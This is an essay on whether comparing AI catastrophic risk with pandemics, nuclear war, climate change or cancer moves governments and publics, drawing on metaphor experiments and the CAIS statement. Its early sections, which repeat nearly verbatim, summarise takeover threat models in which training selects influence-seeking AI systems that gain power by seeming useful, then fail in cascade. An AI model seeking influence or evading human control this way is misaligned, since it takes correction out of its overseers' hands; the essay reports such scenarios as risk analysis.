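# Comparing AI risk to pandemics and military threats: does it help governments and the public act on slow-building dangers?

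## Slow-building AI risk and the threats it is compared with

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several companies that build AI, warn that the technology could kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the world's affairs. They often compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war or military conflict to convey how serious they think the danger is. Governments have long taken those threats seriously, stockpiling vaccines, keeping armies and signing arms treaties. AI has no comparable record of mass death, and some of the harm that researchers expect from it would grow over years, with no outbreak or attack to mark its start. It is hard to tell whether comparisons with familiar threats lead publics and governments to act on a danger of that kind, partly because people use "slow", "like a pandemic" and "priority" in several senses.

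AI catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Writers disagree about how severe the harm must be to count. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are a subset. Chin examines six catastrophic risks, two of which are sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. The leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities relevant to sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they don't usually test for gradual loss of control.

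### Two ways for a danger to build slowly

A slow-building risk is one whose causes or harms grow over years before most people notice them. It may end in a sudden disaster, as when strain builds along a fault for a century before an earthquake. The harm may also accumulate gradually, as silt does in a harbour, until nobody can reverse it, and no single date marks when that happens.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sketched both in *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay on the forum LessWrong. He thought a real AI catastrophe would probably differ from the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

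Christiano's version with a sudden ending starts with developers training AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. An influence-seeking system can gain influence by performing well, so training may keep such systems along with the honest ones. For a long time they gain influence by being useful, making money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. People understand the problem in general terms, but they cannot measure the total risk and the remedies are expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. However, if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to go wrong. Their failures make the shock worse, and more systems fail until humans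 cannot recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of harm that accumulates without any such crash. It observes that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. Most governments, for example, live on taxes from people who work, which gives them a reason to educate those people and allow them a say. If AI did most of the work and the taxes came from AI profits, a government would lose much of its reason to invest in its citizens and would face fewer consequences for ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their populations. Automated police and soldiers would remove a further check, since human soldiers can refuse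 orders. Elections might continue throughout. Even without any AI system plotting or any sudden jump in ability, people could end up with no means of getting their influence back. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the problem and stop it, because the usual remedies make it worse. If the state distributes AI wealth to people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on shaping policy and opinion. In the slow half of his essay, "going out with a whimper", Christiano wrote that people really would get richer for a while, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that did slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

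The philosopher Petr Jedlička finds the forecast of a steady slide too smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back against technologies and reshape them. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might set off major social conflict before the AI arrives, and the path could then branch, reverse or jump. I think this is a strong objection to the forecast, though it does not establish that the resistance would succeed.

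## Slow-building AI risk and the threats it is compared with

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several companies that build AI, warn that it could kill very large numbers of people or end human control over world affairs. To convey how seriously they mean this, they often compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war or military conflict. Governments have long taken those threats seriously by stockpiling vaccines, keeping armies and signing arms treaties. AI has no comparable record of mass death, and some of the harm that researchers expect from it would grow over years, with no first outbreak or first shot to mark its start. It is hard to tell whether comparisons with familiar threats lead the public and governments to act on such a danger, partly because people use "slow", "like a pandemic" and "priority" in several senses.

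AI catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Writers differ on how severe a harm must be to count. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are a subset of catastrophic risks. Chin examines six catastrophic risks and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities relevant to sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for those relevant to gradual loss of control.

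### Two ways for a danger to build slowly

A slow-building risk is one whose causes or harms grow over years before most people notice them. It may end in a sudden disaster, as when strain builds along a fault for a century before an earthquake. Or the harm may add up gradually, as when a harbour silts up, and become irreversible without any one date marking the change.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay on the forum LessWrong, that a real AI catastrophe would probably not look like the stereotype. In the stereotype, a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everybody else.

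In Christiano's version with a sudden ending, developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence can gain it by performing well, so training may keep such systems along with the harmless ones. For a long time they gain influence by being useful, making money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. People understand the problem in general terms, but they cannot measure the total risk and the remedies may be expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. Christiano noted that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning. The end comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail under the shock, their failures make it worse, and more systems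 fail until humans cannot recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how harm could accumulate without any such crash. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. Most governments, for example, depend on taxes from workers, which gives them a reason to educate workers and allow them a say. If AI did most of the work and the taxes came from AI profits, a government would lose much of its reason to invest in its citizens and could ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their populations. Automated police and soldiers would remove a further check, since human soldiers can refuse orders. Elections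 might continue throughout. This scenario requires neither a plotting AI nor a sudden jump in ability, yet people could lose their influence with no means of getting it back. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the danger and stop it, because some of the obvious remedies make the problem worse. If the state hands out AI wealth to people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on shaping policy and opinion. In "going out with a whimper", the half of his essay about slow failure, Christiano wrote that people really would be getting richer for a while, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that did slow down would fall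 behind economically and militarily.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that such gradual scenarios are too smooth. Feedback in them only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back against technologies and reshape them. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might set off major social conflict before the AI arrives, and the path could then branch, reverse or jump. This is a strong objection to forecasts of a steady decline, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed.

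In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, terms that often come up in this discussion. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard example is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, that pursues a badly chosen goal. A risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions pile up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

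The definition of accumulative AI risk includes a trigger, so it can end suddenly. Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040, after AI has polluted public information, spread surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The disaster would be sudden for people living through it, but it counts as accumulative because many AI systems have damaged many institutions over years, whereas the decisive story has a single system as the root cause. The tax scenario can unfold without any sudden event. This difference matters for comparisons because a danger that ends in a crash at least resembles a war or a pandemic in its last stage, while a gradual loss of influence hardly resembles either.

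In 2026 researchers also began to disagree openly about whether the danger is slow. Christiano himself now thinks it may be close. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within that year nearer 10% than 1%. His reason is that AI increasingly does the work of developing AI, so each improvement can speed up the next. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reasoning at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

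In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He then brought together two researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagreed about how likely an "intelligence explosion" is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel's summary of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20% and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

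Among those who expect slower change, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that classed AI with electricity and the internet. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since AI systems could improve within months while hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to absorb them. If Christiano is right, though, most of the slow build-up is already over, and a comparison that takes ten years to change people's minds is of little use.

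### Four kinds of comparison

People use the word "analogy" for at least four different things. Each needs its own evidence, so a valid objection to one may not apply to another.

Some writers argue that AI could help cause a pandemic or a war, for instance by helping somebody design a pathogen. This is a causal claim rather than an analogy. Angela Kellett makes a claim of this kind in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), a report on an 18-month project about nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers. According to Kellett, the project's lesson was that AI adds a new category of risk and also changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing ones. Checking her claim would mean finding out whether AI systems make such attacks easier or crises harder to manage.

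A comparison can serve as a model for institutions to manage AI risk. The usual proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes controls similar to the non-proliferation system, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, the model is financial regulation, with separate bodies watching separate sectors and sharing what they find. The choice of institution therefore depends on which slow danger it is meant to address. An AI inspectorate can succeed even if AI differs from a bomb in most respects, provided that inspectors can check the relevant activity.

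Someone who draws a structural analogy goes further and claims that AI risk works like another threat, so what held for one should hold for the other. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. If AI harms add up in the same way, a regulator who approves each product on its own merits will miss the danger, much as one who tested each car but never measured the air would. Differences between the two threats, called disanalogies, may mean that the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the social systems AI might erode have no outside reference point against which to measure the damage.

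A ranking comparison implies much less about how AI works. It means that AI risk deserves the same priority as another threat. A health minister who ranks heart disease alongside cancer is not suggesting that the two diseases work the same way, so an oncologist who explained how they differ would not have rebutted the minister's claim.

### The CAIS statement

The most prominent comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war is about how much priority they should get. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...".

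Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories to the AI extinction statement at publication. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders of Meta did not sign. People with first-hand knowledge of the older threats also signed, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and scientists who study pandemics and nuclear technology. Other signatories included the congressman Ted Lieu and professors from Chinese universities.

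The Center for AI Safety hoped a short statement would open up discussion, because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The statement was also meant to create common knowledge, which exists when people know something and know that others know it too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Once hundreds of respected colleagues have signed in public, the researcher knows that others share the worry and that they know it is shared.

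The statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction, or how quickly. Pandemics and nuclear war also differ from each other, since a virus, unlike a missile, spreads without orders. The statement compares AI with them only in scale and in the priority governments should give it. People could therefore sign it while disagreeing about the mechanism. The signatories include Kasirzadeh, who argues that an AI catastrophe could build up gradually, and people who fear a sudden takeover.

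Critics nevertheless often read the statement as a structural analogy and reply that AI is not like a virus or a bomb. The material around the statement encourages such comparisons. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which is a claim about size. In the same release Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb. He added that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war. These remarks invite readers to apply lessons from one threat to the other. Fortune then described the signatories as warning of threats to survival "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics, so many readers received a statement about priorities as a claim about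 likeness or size.

Objections to the analogy therefore apply to the press release but hardly to the statement. But the statement contains no evidence that the risk is large, and its force comes from who signed it. A reader who thinks extinction from AI is close to impossible has no reason to accept the ranking. "Alongside" is also vague, since a government could put AI on the same list as pandemics and spend a hundredth as much on it.

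### Concern, salience and priority

In support of the statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. A figure like that measures, at most, concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue. It doesn't measure salience, which is how prominent the issue is in their minds when nobody prompts them, or priority, which is how it ranks against other issues competing for attention, money or law-making time.

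A hypothetical survey shows how much these can differ. A pollster recruits 1,000 adults and gives half of them a paragraph comparing AI with pandemics. A week later she phones everyone and asks the open-ended question first, because mentioning AI before it would bias the answers.

| Measure | Question | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | 2% name AI | 2% name AI |
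| Concern | How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe? | 60% very or somewhat worried | 70% very or somewhat worried |
| Priority | Rank these eight issues for next year's budget. | AI comes seventh | AI comes seventh |

The comparison could raise concern by ten percentage points in a survey without changing what the same voters want from the budget. Agreement with the CAIS sentence in a poll is not evidence that people want the budget to change either, because a respondent can agree that AI should be a priority without giving up anything else.

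The same gap can exist inside a government. A minister may tell interviewers that AI frightens her and raise it in cabinet unprompted, but still give the year's free slots for new laws to housing and the police.

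## How a comparison carries beliefs from one threat to another

A comparison can raise AI's rank among a government's concerns only if it first changes what somebody believes about AI. When a speaker compares AI to a pandemic, the pandemic is the source, meaning the familiar threat, and AI is the target, meaning the less familiar threat the speaker wants to explain. Listeners already hold beliefs about pandemics, for instance that a virus causes them and that early action saves lives. They will apply only some of these beliefs to AI.

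### Matching one structure to another

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential account of how people do this in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She separated the attributes of single objects from the relations between objects. Being yellow is an attribute of the sun, while attracting the planets is a relation between the sun and the planets. One of her examples was the old comparison of the atom with the solar system, which people interpret roughly as follows:

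1. They pair up the objects. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons.
2. They drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. They keep relations. The sun attracts the planets, so the nucleus attracts the electrons.
4. They prefer relations that hang together. The sun attracts the planets and is far heavier than they are, and these two facts together explain why the planets go round it. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but this has nothing to do with their orbits, so people leave it behind.

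Gentner called the preference in the last step systematicity. Suppose source objects *a* and *b* correspond to target objects *a′* and *b′*. A relation R(*a*, *b*) suggests R(*a′*, *b′*), while an attribute A(*a*) suggests nothing about *a′*. Relations are most likely to carry over when a larger relation connects them, as in CAUSE[R₁(*a*, *b*), R₂(*b*, *a*)].

People know that each infection in a pandemic causes more infections, so a week's delay makes the outbreak much harder to stop. According to Gentner's theory, someone who hears that AI is like a pandemic will carry over this connected knowledge rather than conclude that AI is tiny or biological. They will look for something in AI that multiplies in the same way, and may assume that it exists. The theory explains how people interpret an analogy, but an analogy that is easy to interpret can still be wrong.

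In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse examined when an analogy justifies a prediction, using the comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls. Molecules move and collide much as the balls do, and Hesse called such known similarities the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the balls having colours when molecules don't, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers the properties that nobody has checked yet, and it makes a comparison useful to a scientist because it suggests what to look for.

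A comparison can also mislead. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light, like sound, reflects and bends round obstacles. Sound waves need something to travel through, so the physicists assumed that light waves did too, and they spent decades looking for this "ether", which does not exist. Many features of older threats may or may not apply to AI. For example, nobody knows whether AI will produce a limited disaster that serves as a warning, as a first outbreak can.

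### The form of the argument

A structural analogy usually has this form:

1. The source has features F₁, F₂, … Fₙ, and it had outcome O.
2. The target has features F₁, F₂, … Fₙ.
3. So the target will probably have outcome O.

Leaders who treat a new crisis as a repeat of an old one reason in the same way. The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone, however many features the cases share. The same shipyard built the *Titanic* and the *Olympic* to nearly the same plans, but the *Titanic* sank on its first voyage in 1912, while the *Olympic* sailed until 1935. Most of the features the ships shared had not caused the sinking, so they were no evidence that the *Olympic* was in danger. One that did matter was the height of the walls dividing the hull, which were too low to stop water spilling from one compartment into the next. The owners soon raised the walls on the *Olympic*.

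The argument therefore also needs the premise that the shared features helped cause the outcome in the source and that nothing in the target will stop them from causing it again. The shared features F support the conclusion only if the outcome O is more likely with them than without them, or P(O | F) > P(O | not F). One source is only one observation, so it provides little evidence about either probability without knowledge of the mechanism. Hesse similarly held that likenesses between source and target justify a prediction only when causal relations connect them to the outcome. She drew the likenesses as horizontal lines and the causal relations within the source and the target as vertical ones.

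A ranking comparison fits the form if O is "deserves priority". The shared features must then be the reasons for the priority, but they need not cause anything. If pandemics deserve priority because they could kill millions and because preparation works, AI has to share those two features, but it doesn't have to spread from person to person.

A simple case shows how to test a structural analogy. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system run its grid, and an engineer objects that the staff will become like pilots who rely on an autopilot. Such pilots get little practice flying by hand, so some of their skill fades, and they may struggle when the autopilot disconnects in an emergency.

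| Feature | Autopilot | AI running the grid | Bearing on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large engineering firm makes it | Yes | Yes | None |
| It does the routine work, so people rarely practise | Yes | Yes | Causes the loss of skill |
| People must take over when it fails | Yes | Yes | Makes the loss of skill dangerous |
| Rules require regular practice in a simulator | Yes | Perhaps not | Without practice, skill would fade faster |
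| People can relearn the skill | Yes | Unknown | Determines whether the loss lasts |

The engineer's analogy holds up well. The conditions that cause pilots to lose skill also exist on the grid, and the main difference, the grid's lack of compulsory practice, makes the problem worse.

The same comparison fails if the engineer uses it to warn that humanity will lose control of AI for good. An airline can switch off its autopilots and retrain its pilots. Unlike the systems in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, autopilots don't seek influence. Nor do they give a government less reason to listen to its citizens, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. An analogy can support one conclusion without supporting a bigger one. The dispute over whether biological risk is a good analogy for AI risk also depends on which conclusion people want to draw.

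### Crime as a beast or a virus

If people transfer connected beliefs from source to target, changing the source should change the remedies they favour. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested this with a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People wanted to find out where the virus came from and stop it spreading, but to catch the beast and then kill or cage it. Calling crime a beast should therefore lead readers to favour police and prisons, while calling it a virus should lead them to favour treating causes such as poverty and bad schools.

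In the main experiment, 485 students read that crime was either "a wild beast preying on" the city of Addison or "a virus infecting" it. Later in the text, crime was "lurking in" every neighbourhood in the beast version and "plaguing" every neighbourhood in the virus version. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what the city should do. In the beast group, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, compared with 56% in the virus group. The gap is large for a change of a few words, though most people in both groups still wanted enforcement. Only 3% identified the metaphor as what had influenced them, while the great majority cited the crime figures.

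Changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", produced a similar gap in an online sample. The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report, or when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by shaping how readers understand what comes after it. A phrase such as "defense systems have weakened" suggests different things to someone thinking about viruses and someone thinking about wild animals. The researchers drew on Gentner's work to explain how people could develop such a way of thinking. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they found that the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it.

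Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the design of the original experiments left room for other explanations, because no group had read a plain version and nobody had asked the readers for their views beforehand. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked people to rank the remedies both before and after reading. They also tried a text without the later metaphorical phrases. None of these changes revealed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more inclined towards enforcement, but equally so whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or a problem. The first three experiments, with about 250 people each, were too small to rule out a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people and again found no effect.

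Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They attributed the missing effect to how one of the five remedies, the one combining neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, had been classified. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), a small group of raters had placed it at 59 in 2011, but a larger group placed it at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, an effect of about five percentage points appeared in both the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues and a new one of their own. They also found a gap in a further experiment that offered only two remedies, more street patrols or better education.

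The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement in the main comparisons. It leaves out answers the researchers could not classify, and the group that read "problem".

| Experiment | People compared | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: propose a remedy, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Same study: propose a remedy, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
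| Same study: choose what to investigate, metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Same study: choose what to investigate, metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment, top choice of five remedies | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: choose between two remedies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The recoding deserves some suspicion because Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after a null result. Under the old coding, the virus readers in the pooled data appeared to favor enforcement more, the opposite of the predicted effect. The experiment with two remedies avoids this problem, since nobody disputes how to classify patrols and education. Its result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time if the metaphor had no effect). Its effect size was 0.09 on Cohen's *w*, a standard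 measure where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. The students' result from 2011 works out at nearly twice that.

A German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication. However, the result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.034) that excluded participants who proposed both kinds of remedy equally. It was not significant under the original scoring.

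The metaphor probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than the first study suggested. In that 2011 study, the gap between the beast and virus groups was wider than the gap between Republicans and other Americans. In the 2015 paper, the metaphor shifted answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by 10 to 20.

We don't know whether the effect would be larger for AI. Steen and colleagues mention a hypothesis that metaphors affect opinion only when people need them to understand the subject. Most people think they understand crime, but far fewer understand how an AI system could escape human control, so a comparison might affect opinion more on AI, at least among people who haven't made up their minds. But these experiments measured which remedy for crime people preferred, not whether they thought crime should come before housing or health. If the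 result carries over, calling AI a weapon or a contagion might change what people want done about it without making it a higher priority for them.

### Slow threats: climate change and cancer

Climate change is a closer match, because its harms also build up over decades. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. It described the effort as a "war" against climate change, a "race" against it, or plainly as the "issue" of climate change, with emission goals set in either the near or the distant future. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, 3,000 Americans took part online.

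People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and they were more willing to save energy and resources. The effect was the same for near and distant goals, so a war comparison may also help warn people about slow dangers. Purchase College's *Framing the Argument for Climate Change* adds that reading about a war made people agree more with the evidence that humans cause global warming.

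Results for the plain wording tended to fall between those for "war" and "race", so "war" had a smaller advantage over the plain wording than over "race". People answered straight after reading, and they did not have to give anything up to say that they would conserve more. For AI, the experiment gives some reason to think that war language could raise concern even if the harm is years away. It provides no evidence about what people would give up or what they would think a month later.

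Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017), in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, tested fuller analogies of the kind someone might use to explain AI risk. They gave 400 Americans each a passage about climate change. Three versions, each about 350 words long, used an analogy. One compared climate change to a disease and asked readers to imagine themselves as the patient's guardian. Another compared preparing for climate change to protecting a house from flood and fire, and the third put the reader on a jury. The remaining group read a passage without an analogy. The researchers wanted to know whether readers would grasp points that matter for decisions, such as that climate change gets worse if nobody acts, that it is hard to reverse, and that nobody can predict exactly where the damage will fall.

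Readers found all three analogies helpful, especially the medical one, which scored about three-quarters of a point higher than the plain passage on a five-point scale. The medical analogy also seemed to make conservatives more convinced that humans cause climate change and that it could bring disasters worse than any on record. The jury analogy made conservatives and moderates less likely to agree that the damage is hard to predict. This may be the kind of unwanted transfer that Gentner's theory would predict, since a jury has to turn doubtful evidence into a verdict, but with so many statistical comparisons in one study, it could easily be chance.

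Raimi and colleagues then repeated the medical test with 200 new people. They again found the analogy helpful, but nearly all the changes in belief disappeared. The analogy did not affect whether people preferred quick action to waiting, or how much they supported any of nine climate policies. With the two studies combined, the average effects on belief were all below 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect, and none was clearly different from zero. The second study was too small to detect effects of that size reliably, so it does not rule out a small effect. The researchers wondered whether cold weather or the American election campaign had affected the results.

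If many listeners say that comparing AI to a disease made things clearer, that is weak evidence that the comparison changed their beliefs. Short comparisons may have even less effect. Raimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which one-sentence comparisons with medicine or engineering taught people no more about climate change than plain statements did, and the CAIS statement is also one sentence long. However, Americans had been arguing about climate change along party lines for years, and in both studies ideology predicted most of what people believed. A comparison could change more minds about AI wherever opinion is less settled, but this would need to be tested with actual AI warnings.

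Research on cancer suggests that a comparison can discourage behaviour that prevents the harm. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz, in *The War on Prevention* (2015), reasoned that fighting an enemy involves attacking it and has little to do with restraint. Much cancer prevention requires restraint, such as drinking less alcohol. In three studies, they found that describing cancer as an enemy made such steps come to mind less readily and weakened people's intention to take them. It did not make people keener on check-ups or treatment.

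This is probably the most worrying of these results for slow-building AI risk. Much of what people could do about gradual loss of control also involves holding back, such as delaying a release or keeping a decision in human hands even though a machine would make it more cheaply. A war comparison may instead suggest doing more, and faster. It also implies an enemy, and listeners may choose a rival country rather than the technology.

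The cancer findings seem to conflict with those of Flusberg and colleagues, since saving energy is self-limiting too, and war language made people more willing to do it. This may be because their article described cutting emissions as the war effort itself. People know that civilians accept rationing in wartime, so restraint can feel like part of the fight if the speaker presents it that way. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, argue that the effects of war metaphors depend heavily on context and that blanket verdicts for or against them are misguided. A warning about AI that used war language would therefore have to make clear that the war requires restraint, and somebody would have to check that listeners understood this.

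### Whether a weak analogy does harm

Even if comparisons have such small effects, some people who work on AI safety argue that a weak one can do harm by inoculating listeners against the real argument. The idea resembles work by the psychologist William McGuire, who found in the early 1960s that people who had read a weak attack on one of their beliefs, together with a rebuttal, were better at resisting a stronger attack later.

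Suppose a campaigner says that AI is like leaded petrol, meaning that a profitable product can spread everywhere before regulators act on the harm. Her listener replies that lead is a poison and software isn't. They talk about the chemistry of lead for ten minutes, and he goes home thinking he has heard and refuted the case for AI risk. When someone later gives him a careful account of how people might lose control of AI, he recognises the topic and stops listening. Arguments by analogy are especially vulnerable to this because a critic can dispute either the facts about the familiar threat or its similarity to the new one.

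Another part of the objection is that if the campaigner can say which features matter, she could leave out the petrol example and just say that companies profit from AI now, that some harms will take years to appear, and that many people will depend on it by then. The example does prove that this sequence of events has happened at least once. But if she uses it as evidence of what usually happens, she also has to count the profitable products that spread just as fast and did little harm, such as the microwave oven.

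The usual reply is that nobody can introduce an unfamiliar danger without some comparison. Even everyday AI vocabulary consists largely of comparisons, such as "learn", "training" and "memory". Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite an estimate that metaphors make up 10–20% of ordinary discourse. They also found that plain wording isn't neutral. When they asked people how severe various phrases made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, while "beast" and "virus" scored nearly 80. So a speaker who avoids comparisons may make the danger sound milder. *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* treats analogies as a resource for public debate because they help people imagine where a new technology might lead. It also criticises most of the research for treating analogies as aids to understanding and neglecting their use in persuasion.

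The reply is right that people need comparisons, but it does not justify any particular one. The campaigner could have named the feature she cared about before mentioning petrol, and admitted early that AI is not a poison. She could also have used two or three very different examples that share the feature, so that her case did not depend on lead. All of this takes time, so it is easier in a long conversation than in a headline, where nobody can answer the reader's first objection.

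The crime and climate experiments cannot show whether inoculation happens with AI, because their participants read a text alone and gave their opinions soon afterwards, without a critic to point out its flaws. A test would have one group read a weak comparison followed by a rebuttal, and another group read neither. A week later, both groups would read the full argument for AI risk. If the group that had seen the rebuttal found that argument less convincing, the objection would be correct, and using a weak comparison would be worse than using none.

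## The pandemic comparison

Most adults remember Covid-19, so people who warn about AI can refer to it without explaining much. Some are thinking of how governments behaved before the disease reached them, and others of how quickly cases multiplied. They rarely mean that AI resembles a virus. Their listeners may think of the lockdowns instead.

### What Covid suggests about institutions

During the first wave of the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote a short post called *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Takeoff" is the field's word for the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. Krakovna used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19%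 a year, whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double.

Krakovna argued that Covid gave the world's institutions opportunities to learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree that something was wrong, and that most institutions wasted them. People often expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer than a fast one because institutions would have time to take these same steps.

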